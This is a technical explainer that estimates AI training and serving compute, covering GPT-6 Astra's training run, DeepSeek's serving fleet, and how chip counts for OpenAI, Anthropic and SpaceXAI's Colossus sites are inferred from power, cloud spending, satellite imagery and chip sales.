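All of these lengths except the last are well within the time OpenAI seems to have had. *GPT 6*, a page on the website LifeArchitect.ai, dates Astra's pre-training to approximately January to July 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists a knowledge cutoff of April 2026, meaning the training data includes information up to that month, so at least some of the training must have happened in April or later. OpenAI could have started earlier and added recent text towards the end.

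Six months is much longer than 109 days. If 100,000 chips had run for 180 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the total would have been 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 1.7 times Epoch AI's estimate, or 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. The dates therefore make an underestimate more plausible than a large overestimate. They are too rough to show that the estimate is too low, because OpenAI may have started with fewer chips or paused the run.

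A run of 109 days sounds realistic, but it probably doesn't confirm the chip count or the compute estimate, because Epoch AI probably used the chip count to make its estimate. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* lists five ways Epoch AI finds a model's training compute: the developer's own figure, counting operations, hardware, cost and benchmark scores. OpenAI has published neither a compute figure nor the parameter count needed to count operations, and Epoch AI avoids using benchmark scores for reasoning models. That leaves hardware and cost, and the chip count is the most specific public information about either.

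If Epoch AI did use the figure of 100,000 chips, the calculation above is circular. Epoch AI would have multiplied that figure by an assumed time and utilisation, so dividing its estimate by the number of chips would only recover those assumptions. The estimate and the chip count would then be one piece of evidence.

Epoch AI's definitions of its confidence grades suggest how much error to allow. Our World in Data's example of a Confident estimate is one based on a technical paper in which a developer reports training on 30,000 H100s for 45 days. An estimate is Likely if the chip count comes from a "vague but trustworthy source". By that standard, Astra's estimate could hardly be better than Likely, which would mean a range from 9.4 × 10²⁵ to 9.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. However, 100,000 chips could not have reached the top of that range. At 50 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, they would have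 performed about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP between the start of January and the launch.

The chip count may also omit some hardware. Clark was describing pre-training, so OpenAI could have used other chips for reinforcement learning. According to Axios, Astra was also the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising training. Those models needed their own chips.

### How fast training compute has grown

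On these estimates, Astra used about 45 times as much training compute as GPT-4. The growth can be split into four factors, if Astra's run took 109 days at 40 per cent utilisation:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-6 Astra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 | 100,000 | 4.0 |
| 16-bit peak per chip (teraFLOP/s) | 312 | 2,500 | 8.0 |
| Days | 95 | 109 | 1.1 |
| Utilisation | 33% | 40% | 1.2 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 45 |

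Faster chips contributed twice as much to the growth in compute as additional chips did. The number of transistors in the processors rose about fifteenfold, from 1.4 quadrillion to a little over 20 quadrillion, which accounts for only part of that growth.

This comparison differs from the broader pattern. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* concludes that the number of chips has probably been the most important driver since 2018, ahead of longer runs and faster hardware. Epoch AI also finds that the training time of leading language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. At that rate, GPT-4's 95 days would have grown to about 300 by the time of Astra. Epoch AI doubts that runs longer than about nine months make economic sense, since a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Astra's implied training time is far below that limit.

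Our World in Data reports that training compute for notable models has grown roughly 4.3 times a year since 2010. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI reports growth of about 5 times a year, with a 90 per cent range of 4 to 6. Because growth compounds, the low end of that range multiplies compute by about 1,000 over five years, and the high end by almost 8,000.

The record for a single model has recently grown more slowly than that:

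| Period | Change in the highest estimate (FLOP) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Grok 3 (March 2023 to February 2025) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.0 times |
| Grok 3 to GPT-6 Astra (February 2025 to September 2026) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 times |

Two or three models are too few to establish a change in the trend, and the last estimate is uncertain. Even if Astra used three times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, growth since Grok 3 would be 3.2 times a year, still below the earlier rate. The slowdown is consistent with the shift to post-training that produced a smaller GPT-5, and it may not last. Huang mentioned 400,000 more GPUs in his post. If they were the same type and OpenAI used them all for a run as long as Astra's, the total would be about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times the current record.

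Missing data is a more serious problem for these comparisons. Half of Epoch AI's notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones, so the known models are a poor sample of the frontier. According to Our World in Data, the seven highest estimates all belong to models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic has no model among them, which is consistent with its statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. But without figures for Anthropic's largest models, nobody outside the company can tell whether Astra holds the record.

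## How many chips it takes to run a model

Training a model requires chips for a few months, but serving it to users requires chips for as long as people use it. To serve a model, the operator first copies its parameters from storage into the chips' high-bandwidth memory. The parameters stay there between requests, so the chips don't have to reload them for each one.

When a request arrives, the chips first process all the tokens in the prompt, the text the model has to respond to, together. They store intermediate results for each token in the KV cache, the conversation's working memory, for use in producing later tokens. The chips then generate the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so every token requires another pass through the model.

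### The fewest chips that hold one copy

The parameters and the working memory must both fit:

fewest chips = (parameters × bytes per parameter + conversations × working memory per conversation) ÷ memory per chip

The result is rounded up to a whole chip. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, and all of them must be in memory even though only 32 billion are active for any one token. Storing them all takes 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits (one byte) each, or 500 gigabytes at 4 bits.

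For each token in a conversation, Kimi K2 stores 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 70 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 7 gigabytes and a hundred such conversations take 700. On GB200 chips, the 8-bit model then needs:

(1,000 + 700) ÷ 186 ≈ 9.1, or 10 chips

| | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip (gigabytes) | 80 | 186 | 288 |
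| 8-bit, parameters only | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| 8-bit, with 100 long conversations | 22 | 10 | 6 |
| 4-bit, parameters only | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 4-bit, with 100 long conversations | 15 | 7 | 5 |

Working memory varies widely between model designs. Llama 3.1 405B stores about 516 kilobytes per token, seven times as much as Kimi K2. At that rate, one conversation of 100,000 tokens would fill more than half of an H100's memory.

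Newer open-weight models are larger. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion parameters and Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion. Storing Kimi K3's parameters alone would take 16 GB200s at 8 bits per parameter or eight at 4 bits, both well under the 72 in one rack.

### Why operators use more than the minimum

At two operations per active parameter, producing a token with Kimi K2 takes 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. A GB200 chip with a peak of 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could in theory process:

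(5 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 78,000 tokens per second

Memory bandwidth makes this impossible when the chip is writing for one person. The chip must read the 32 gigabytes of active parameters (at 8 bits) once for each new token, and at 8 terabytes per second it can do so at most 250 times a second. Its arithmetic circuits would be busy about 0.3 per cent of the time.

Operators group requests so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for the next token of many conversations, which then share the time spent reading. If every conversation used the same 32 billion parameters, a group of about 310 conversations would keep the arithmetic circuits busy.

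A mixture of experts needs much larger groups, because different conversations use different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for one token but may have to load nearly all 671 billion for a large group. The group is big enough when the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. With GB200 chips and 8-bit numbers:

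(671 × 10⁹) ÷ (8 × 10¹²) × (5 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (74 × 10⁹) ≈ 5,700 conversations

The first division gives how many seconds one chip needs to read the whole model, and the second division gives how many tokens it can process per second. Adding chips doesn't change the answer, since bandwidth and arithmetic speed grow together, but each chip handles fewer conversations. With 144 chips, each would handle about 40. The calculation leaves out the time spent reading the conversations' working memory. Grouping conversations doesn't reduce that time, because each has its own memory.

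Larger groups also mean slower answers. DeepSeek published charts of this trade-off for one of its models on the B200, a version of Blackwell, with the experts spread over 64 chips. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an article from December 2026, gives values that its author read off the charts by eye. Dividing each by the number of conversations gives the speed that one user sees:

| Conversations per chip | Tokens written per second, per chip | Tokens per second, per conversation |
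|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,900 | 363 |
| 16 | 5,600 | 350 |
| 32 | 10,500 | 328 |
| 64 | 17,900 | 280 |
| 128 | 23,800 | 186 |
| 256 | 27,600 | 108 |

A chip handling 256 conversations produces almost ten times as many tokens as one handling eight, but each user waits a little over three times as long. Going from 128 to 256 conversations adds only 16 per cent to the chip's output. An operator that sells fast answers can therefore need several times as many chips as one that sells slow answers from the same model.

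Spreading a model over more chips also helps. DeepSeek compared splitting the experts across 8 chips with splitting them across 64, and the 64-chip arrangement generated more tokens per chip at every point on the chart because each chip had fewer experts to read. Once bandwidth is no longer the limit, adding chips stops helping and the extra communication slows the system down.

### DeepSeek's serving fleet

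DeepSeek is one of the few developers that have published both how many chips they use to serve their models and how many tokens those chips process. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an English repost of the disclosure, covers the 24 hours from noon Beijing time on 27 February 2025. DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture, ran on an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips. The peak was 278 servers, or 2,224 chips. At night, when fewer people used the models, DeepSeek moved some of the servers to research and training.

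The average of 1,814 chips is close to the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3. The processors in those 1,814 chips have about 145 trillion transistors in total, less than 1 per cent of the number in the cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra.

During the day, the fleet received 608 billion tokens and generated 168 billion. Of the tokens it received, 342 billion were in text it had already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. DeepSeek had kept the intermediate results for that text on disk, so the fleet only had to load them.

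Dividing all 776 billion tokens by 86,400 seconds and 1,814 chips gives an average of about 4,950 tokens per chip per second. About 1,070 of those were written in answers, and the rest were read from prompts. Both figures are averages across all the chips, but DeepSeek reads prompts on one set of servers and writes answers on another.

The repost gives speeds of 73,700 tokens per second for reading and 14,800 for writing, and attributes them to "each H800". Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) attributes them to each H800 node, a server of eight chips. The totals show that the second version is right. At those speeds, reading 608 billion tokens in a day takes 95.5 units and writing 168 billion takes 131.4. The sum, 226.9, matches the number of servers, not chips.

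| | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in 24 hours (billions) | 608 | 168 |
| Chips needed at the published speed | 764 | 1,051 |
| Tokens per second, per chip | 9,200 | 1,850 |
| The same, without cached tokens | 4,000 | 1,850 |
| Share of the theoretical maximum | 15% | 7% |

The theoretical maximum in the last row is 26,700 tokens per second. It assumes two operations per token for each of 37 billion active parameters and an 8-bit peak speed of 1,979 teraFLOP/s. Attention requires additional operations, so the chips did somewhat more work than the percentages indicate. Even so, an estimate based on peak speed alone would have given about a fourteenth of the actual number of writing chips.

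DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits could fit on as few as nine H800s, which have 720 gigabytes of memory in total. The disclosure shows that DeepSeek used many more, with 32 chips in each unit that processed prompts and 144 in each unit that generated answers.

Nine chips would have had only 49 gigabytes left for conversations. On average, the model kept 4,989 tokens of text in working memory while writing each token. That much text takes about 0.35 gigabytes, so nine chips would have had room for about 140 conversations, or 16 per chip. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so a chip writing 1,850 per second must have handled about 88 conversations at once. Working memory for those conversations would take 31 of the chip's 80 gigabytes, which were freed by spreading the experts over 144 chips.

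### Newer measurements

Benchmarks usually show higher speeds than live services because they can keep every chip supplied with similar requests, while real users send prompts of varying length at irregular times. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an attempt to match DeepSeek's system with open-source software on 96 H100s. With 2,000-token prompts, the open-source system generated 22,300 tokens per second per server, or about 2,800 per chip, which is roughly 50% more than DeepSeek's daily average.

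On Blackwell, the speed promised to each user changes the result more than the choice of chip does. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · GPU 对比* compares B200 and H200 chips running DeepSeek R1 with 8-bit numbers:

| Tokens per second for each user | B200, tokens per second per chip | H200, tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2,701 | 422 |
| 98 | 521 | 152 |
| 136 | 255 | 40 |

The B200's advantage over the H200 is 3.4 to 6.4 times, although its peak 8-bit speed is only 2.3 times as high. H100-equivalents are based on peak speed, so they understate how many older chips would be needed to replace a B200 in this job.

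A rack of 72 linked chips does even better. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip 对比* gives 7,073 tokens per second for each GB200 in such a rack, at 37 tokens per second per user. The test used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. If the figure counts tokens read as well as tokens written, each chip wrote only about 790 per second. Rubin results were not yet available when SemiAnalysis wrote *InferenceX Articles*, which says Nvidia had committed to submitting them.

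DeepSeek has also published newer figures from its live service, but without a chip count. In October 2026 it said a single cluster running its V4.1 Flash model handled 155 trillion tokens a day, according to 卜's *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架*. That is 200 times the total from February 2025. The company processes prompts on ordinary eight-chip servers and generates answers on groups of 64 to 128 linked chips.

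Most of the increase probably required little arithmetic. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) gives figures from December for Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip, when 97.2 per cent of prompt tokens were already in the cache. The average prompt had 98,440 tokens, typical of AI agents that send a long and growing record of their work with every request. At full load, one chip processed 26,030 new tokens per second, or 929,600 if cached tokens are included, about 36 times as many for the same work.

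*DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026) notes that these results come from only two hours of traffic. It also gives a rate of about 78,000 new tokens per second for the Nvidia chip DeepSeek used as a comparison. If 97.2 per cent of the 155 trillion daily tokens were also cached, about 640 of those Nvidia chips could read the rest at full load. The real cluster must be larger because it also has to write answers and handle busy hours. Calculating how many chips it needs for writing would require knowing how many of the tokens were output.

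The cache needs its own hardware. 卜 puts DeepSeek's main cache at about 100 pebibytes, or 113,000 terabytes, and says the company keeps agent entries for three days and chatbot entries for seven. If that storage is flash with three bits per cell, it contains about 3 × 10¹⁷ transistors, more than the processors and high-bandwidth memory of 100,000 Blackwell chips combined.

### From daily tokens to total chips

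An outsider who knows a provider's token volume can estimate its serving fleet:

chips = tokens per second ÷ average tokens per second per chip

Google publishes a suitable volume. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that developers and companies were sending about 22 billion tokens a minute through its model APIs, the interfaces that let other software use its models. By October the figure was nearly 32 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That is 533 million tokens per second, or 46 trillion a day. At DeepSeek's 2025 average:

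(533 × 10⁶) ÷ 4,950 ≈ 108,000 chips

An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this is also about 108,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Google's models may have far more or far fewer active parameters than DeepSeek-V3. The mixture of cached, new and written tokens may differ, and Google's chips and software may use each H100-equivalent more efficiently than DeepSeek did in early 2025. It is reasonable to allow for an error of a factor of three in either direction for each of these. If the three errors are independent, they combine to a factor of about 6.7, which gives a range from 16,000 to 720,000 H100-equivalents.

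If the true number is below even that range, cached tokens are the most likely reason. DeepSeek's one cluster handled more than three times as many tokens a day as Google's APIs, but it is unlikely to have had three times as many chips. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* criticised an earlier Google total for reflecting computing effort more than real use. Computing effort is the ideal measure for estimating chips, but a token total doesn't measure it unless the provider says how many tokens came from a cache.

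Google also serves its models outside its APIs. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all of the company's products. The same method gives an estimate of about 250,000 H100-equivalents for that volume, with a range from 37,000 to 1.7 million. Other developers' published volumes may leave out tokens processed by copies of their models that cloud companies run. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's serving of OpenAI's models could take up to a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI's own fleet.

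The calculation gives the average number of chips in use, but a provider needs more at busy times. DeepSeek's peak was 23 per cent above its average.

### The chips behind one answer

At 21 tokens per second, DeepSeek would have taken 24 seconds in February 2025 to write a 500-token answer to a prompt of 1,000 new tokens. The work would have used a group of 144 chips, because the model's experts were spread across all of them, but those chips were writing about 12,700 other answers at the same time.

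The answer's share of the hardware is much smaller than 144 chips for 24 seconds:

1,000 ÷ 4,000 + 500 ÷ 1,850 ≈ 0.5 chip-seconds

So the exchange used the equivalent of one chip for half a second. Estimates of the energy per answer depend on this share. A reasoning model that wrote 10,000 tokens would have used about 5.4 chip-seconds to write them, spread over eight minutes.

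## Estimating a company's chips from power, buildings and spending

A developer's token volume gives a rough idea of how many chips it needs for serving, but the developer also needs chips for research and training. To estimate the whole fleet, outsiders can use something that grows with it: the electricity the chips draw, the bill for renting them, the buildings that hold them, or the revenue of the companies that sell them.

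### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed the electrical power of its computing over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts this at about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert the 1.9 gigawatts into a number of chips, Epoch AI had to decide what the figure covers, how much power each chip needs and which chips OpenAI has.

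OpenAI's figure could mean IT power, which excludes cooling, or the power of whole data centres. Epoch AI thinks it is 90 per cent likely to mean IT power, partly because that is what the industry usually quotes. Epoch AI also allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way, and for a small error in OpenAI's total, which is more likely to be too low than too high. Its central estimate of IT power is 1,950 megawatts.

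Epoch AI estimates the power per chip by dividing a complete server's power rating by its number of GPUs, which gives 1,275 watts for an H100 and 1,833 for a GB200. It then adds about 14 per cent for the other computing equipment in the building, raising the figures to 1,453 and 2,090 watts.

OpenAI hasn't published its mix of chips. Epoch AI assumes that the company's additions each year match what Nvidia sold that year, with a delay of about a quarter for installation. By the end of 2025 this gives 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell. A Hopper counts as one H100-equivalent (H100e) and a GB200 as 2.53, so:

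(1.48 + 2.53) ÷ (1.48 × 1,453 watts + 2,090 watts) ≈ 945 H100e per megawatt

1,950 × 945 ≈ 1.84 million H100e

Epoch AI's full model gives 1.74 million H100e. The simple version is probably higher because it leaves out OpenAI's older A100s, which do much less computing per watt. Epoch AI estimates that the 0.2 gigawatts OpenAI had in 2023 powered 103,000 H100e, or about 515 per megawatt. Using that rate for the first 200 megawatts would lower the simple estimate to 1.76 million.

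The 90 per cent range is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e. If the 1.9 gigawatts included cooling, the total could be little more than a million. The mix of chips affects the estimate about as much. At 1,950 megawatts, a fleet of only Hoppers would equal 1.3 million H100e, and a fleet of only GB200s would equal 2.4 million. OpenAI was training models on GB200s early, so they may have made up a larger share of its chips than of the average Nvidia customer's, which would make the estimate too low.

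### From cloud bills to chips

OpenAI rents nearly all its computing power, so its cloud bill offers another way to estimate the fleet. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 bill by an hourly price would give the average fleet during the year, which was much smaller than the fleet in December. The calculation therefore needs the rate of spending at the end of the year. If spending grew smoothly by a factor of g each year:

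end-of-year rate = annual spending × (g × ln g) ÷ (g − 1)

OpenAI's spending grew by a factor of 2.4, so the rate at the end of 2025 was about $24.5 billion a year. Epoch AI, which also allows for other patterns of growth, gets a median of 1.64 million H100e from the spending data. With smooth growth, that corresponds to a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour:

$24.5 billion ÷ (8,760 hours × $1.70) ≈ 1.64 million H100e

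The price is the least certain input. The same spending would pay for 2.15 million H100e at $1.30 an hour, or 1.4 million at $2. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range is 1.14 to 2.41 million, somewhat wider than the range estimated from power.

The two medians differ by only 6 per cent, although one calculation starts from megawatts and the other from dollars. An error in the watts per chip or the hourly price would affect only one of the estimates. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI read the 1.9 gigawatts as IT power partly because the alternative gives a surprisingly low number of chips. If the spending data helped to make that number look low, the estimates agree partly because Epoch AI chose the reading that fits the spending data.

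The two estimates also agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the 384,000 from power. That gap is a better guide to the usual error than the close match for 2025. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity for the end of each year, while the spending method requires guessing how the bill grew from month to month.

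### A rival's memo and Anthropic's bill

Anthropic has published no comparable power figures. Epoch AI's main source for the end of 2025 is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. Roughly half of that probably ran Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100e per megawatt. For the Nvidia chips and Google TPUs in the rest of the fleet, Epoch AI uses 977. With its central values of 1,377 megawatts and a 52 per cent share for Trainium2:

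1,377 × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The share of Trainium2 is a guess, but raising it from 20 to 80 per cent lowers the estimate by only 15 per cent.

Anthropic's spending suggests a much smaller fleet. According to the memo, the company had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, but it reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud computing in 2025. The table applies the same spending calculation to both companies, assuming $1.70 per H100e-hour and smooth growth.

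| End of 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Power (gigawatts) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Source of the power figure | OpenAI | OpenAI's memo about Anthropic |
| H100e from power (millions) | 1.74 | 1.19 |
| 90 per cent range (millions) | 1.25 to 2.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Cloud spending in 2024 (billions) | $6.8 | $2.5 |
| Cloud spending in 2025 (billions) | $16.3 | $6.8 |
| H100e from spending at $1.70 an hour (millions) | 1.64 | 0.72 |

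OpenAI was writing to its own investors, so it had a motive to make its lead look large by understating the capacity of Anthropic, a competitor. The spending figures suggest that it overstated Anthropic's capacity instead.

Cheaper chips could explain part of the difference. Anthropic uses many Trainiums and TPUs, which tend to cost less than Nvidia chips of the same speed. Price could explain the whole difference only if Anthropic paid about $1.03 per H100e-hour, which seems low given that long-term contracts for H100s cost about $1.30 in August 2025. Anthropic may also have added much of its capacity late in the year, which would increase its chip count in December without adding much to its spending for the year.

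Anthropic's $6.8 billion bill may be partly an estimate, because it exactly equals the sum of two figures in Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending. One is $4.1 billion for research and training, as reported by The Information, a technology news site. The other is $2.7 billion for serving, which Epoch AI calculated from projected revenue and a gross margin of 40 per cent.

Amazon's buildings support the higher estimate. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Amazon had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at a campus in Indiana that it built for Anthropic. A second site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also used, had about 200,000 H100e. If Anthropic had only 720,000 H100e in total, its Nvidia chips and TPUs would have totaled between 50,000 and 250,000 H100e. That is low for a company that rented significant numbers of both, so its fleet was probably closer to a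 million H100e.

The totals for the two companies also cover slightly different things. Epoch AI counts the chips that cloud companies use to serve Claude to their own customers, about a tenth of Anthropic's computing power, because Anthropic pays for them. It leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models, because OpenAI did not pay for those.

### Why 2026 spending is harder to convert

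Both companies have since spent far more. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing by the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023, according to You.

Converting these sums into chip counts at 2025 prices could give estimates that are much too high. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. If they are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is about $11.50 per chip-hour, or $4.50 per H100e-hour. A year earlier, a GB200 cost about $3.30 an hour on a long contract. The SpaceX price may include other services or a premium for quick delivery.

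$40 billion a year would pay for 2.7 million H100e at $1.70 per H100e-hour, or about a million at $4.50. Most of Anthropic's contracts are probably older and cheaper than Google's, so 2.7 million may be closer, but nobody outside the company can calculate its average price. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing power to more than triple in 2026 if newer chips provide more computing per dollar. Contracts like Google's make that less certain.

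### Reading a data centre from above

Epoch AI also estimates the capacity of individual sites. According to its documentation, it finds them through news reports, satellite images and its earlier research, then examines the images alongside permits and company disclosures. The chips aren't visible from above, but much of the equipment that supports them is, because it stands outdoors or on the roof.

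Cooling equipment is especially useful for estimating chip numbers, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a data centre can't run more chips for long than it can cool. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had 121 large chillers in September 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that they could support 200 megawatts, or about 1.65 megawatts each. At 2,090 watts per GB200, that would be enough for about 96,000 chips.

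Utility documents and permits give another limit on the number of chips at a site. Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, cites a document from Memphis's utility that shows the older Colossus 1 site received 150 megawatts from the grid in May 2025 and had requested 150 more. By the end of that year, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells, which would need about 350 megawatts at Epoch AI's rates. An estimate based only on the grid connection can therefore be too low for a site with its own generators.

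Estimating the number of chips from a site's power requires knowing the type of chip. A repost of an Epoch AI note, *Largest AI Data Center*, explains that most of Epoch's site estimates use the efficiency of the most-sold chips, adjusted for the company. Because chips differ in efficiency, a site with more power can have less computing capacity. In early November 2026, the largest site by power was Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, at 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If the Indiana chips are all Trainium2s, they amount to about 780,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 1.1 million at Colossus 2.

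Adding up sites rarely gives a company's whole fleet. When Epoch AI published *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, thirteen large American sites had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered worldwide. The rest were in smaller, foreign or untracked data centres. OpenAI spreads its work across many sites owned by several cloud companies, so adding up sites gives only a minimum for its fleet.

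### Colossus 2

SpaceXAI, which was called xAI before SpaceX bought it, develops Grok and owns both Colossus sites. Colossus 2 is one of the best-documented large data centres because SpaceX gave exact chip counts in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI worked out when each group of chips began running, partly from satellite images.

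| Date | Evidence | Blackwell chips | IT power (megawatts) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Turbines and batteries appear connected | 110,000 | 239 | 278,000 |
| January 2026 | More cooling nearly complete, not yet running | 110,000 | 239 | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | New cooling running | 220,000 | 490 | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | Cooling and turbines sufficient for the next phase | 440,000 | 946 | 1,112,000 |
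| February 2027 (projected) | Third building complete | about 720,000 | 1,531 | 1,824,000 |

For June, Epoch AI calculated that the cooling could support about 850 megawatts of computing equipment and the generators about 900. Its estimate of 946 megawatts is higher because it relies on the number of chips in the S-1. Using the images alone would have given an estimate about a tenth lower, which shows the size of the error.

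A figure in gigawatts can also cover different things. SpaceX reported 1.0 gigawatts of "compute power" for the two Colossus sites combined at the end of March 2026. At Epoch AI's figure for watts per chip, the chips there would have needed about 840 megawatts. Cooling could account for the difference, or SpaceX may have counted equipment that was not yet running.

Elon Musk has tended to announce computing capacity before it is running. Early in 2026 he said that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt. The site's advertised 550,000 Blackwells would have needed about 1.15 gigawatts. But 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that satellite images showed cooling for only 350 megawatts. Epoch AI's timeline puts the power in use at an estimated 239 megawatts that January and 946 megawatts by June, so Musk's figure was roughly five months early.

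Much of the confusion comes from mixing up installed, powered and planned chips. Installed chips are in racks but may lack electricity or cooling. Powered chips have both and can run. Planned chips may exist only as an order or an announcement. Epoch AI's current figures cover capacity that can already draw power.

In September 2026, SpaceXAI planned to add 660,000 GPUs by the end of the year, for a total of nearly 1.44 million, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). That implies the company had about 780,000 before the additions. Epoch AI counted about 670,000 powered chips at the two Colossus sites in June. The other 110,000 may have arrived over the summer or not yet been powered.

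Power is the main obstacle to the target. If the new chips are GB300s, which need about 2,200 watts each, 660,000 of them would draw almost 1.5 gigawatts, not counting cooling. The company was building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its systems fully online. Epoch AI's August projections imply about 950,000 chips at the two sites by February 2027, which is two-thirds of SpaceXAI's target for the end of 2026.

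On 29 November, Musk wrote that a new grid connection would give Colossus 2 "almost a gigawatt of additional power" (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*). A gigawatt could run about 450,000 GB300s, not counting the power needed for cooling. But the site has relied heavily on gas turbines, and the company could use some of the grid power to replace them. It would then have less power for additional chips.

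Plans for later years are larger and less certain. SpaceX expects to build about 13 gigawatts in 2027. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) considers this possible and identifies sites for more than 9 gigawatts, but only 3.6 gigawatts were under construction in early November.

The chips at a site may also serve several companies, so an estimate can count them twice, once for the owner and once for the tenant. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. The two sites had about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, and Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI could use about 1.1 million of them. Google's 110,000 GPUs would reduce that by another 280,000 H100e starting in October.

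### From chip sales to a world total

An analyst can estimate the world total from chip makers' accounts. The analyst splits each maker's AI chip revenue by chip type and divides each part by that type's average price. For example, $30 billion of revenue at $30,000 a chip would mean a million chips. The analyst then multiplies each chip count by the H100e per chip and adds up the results for all makers. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, report revenue. For Amazon's and Huawei's chips, Epoch AI relies on company statements and outside estimates.

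Chip makers rarely publish exact sales numbers or prices, so dividing a company's spending among chip types takes judgement. The split matters because a dollar usually buys more computing when spent on a new chip than on an old one. By January 2026, Nvidia earned most of its AI revenue from the B300 and less than a tenth from the H100, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

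The total of 15 million in that title was soon out of date. Epoch AI now estimates that Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. Google had TPUs equal to about 3.7 million H100e, and Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, equal to 0.9 million H100e, by early 2026. These add up to nearly 18 million H100e, not counting AMD or Huawei.

Not all of those chips were running. Nvidia records a sale after delivery, but the customer may be a server manufacturer that still has to build the chips into racks and ship them. Installation then takes more time. The cloud company CoreWeave once needed about three months after delivery to get hardware working, but had cut this to weeks by late 2025. Overheating racks delayed many GB200s for months in early 2025.

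Even a short delay has a large effect when sales are growing quickly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If the total stock grows at the same rate, the share running after a delay of d years is:

share running = 2.5^(−d)

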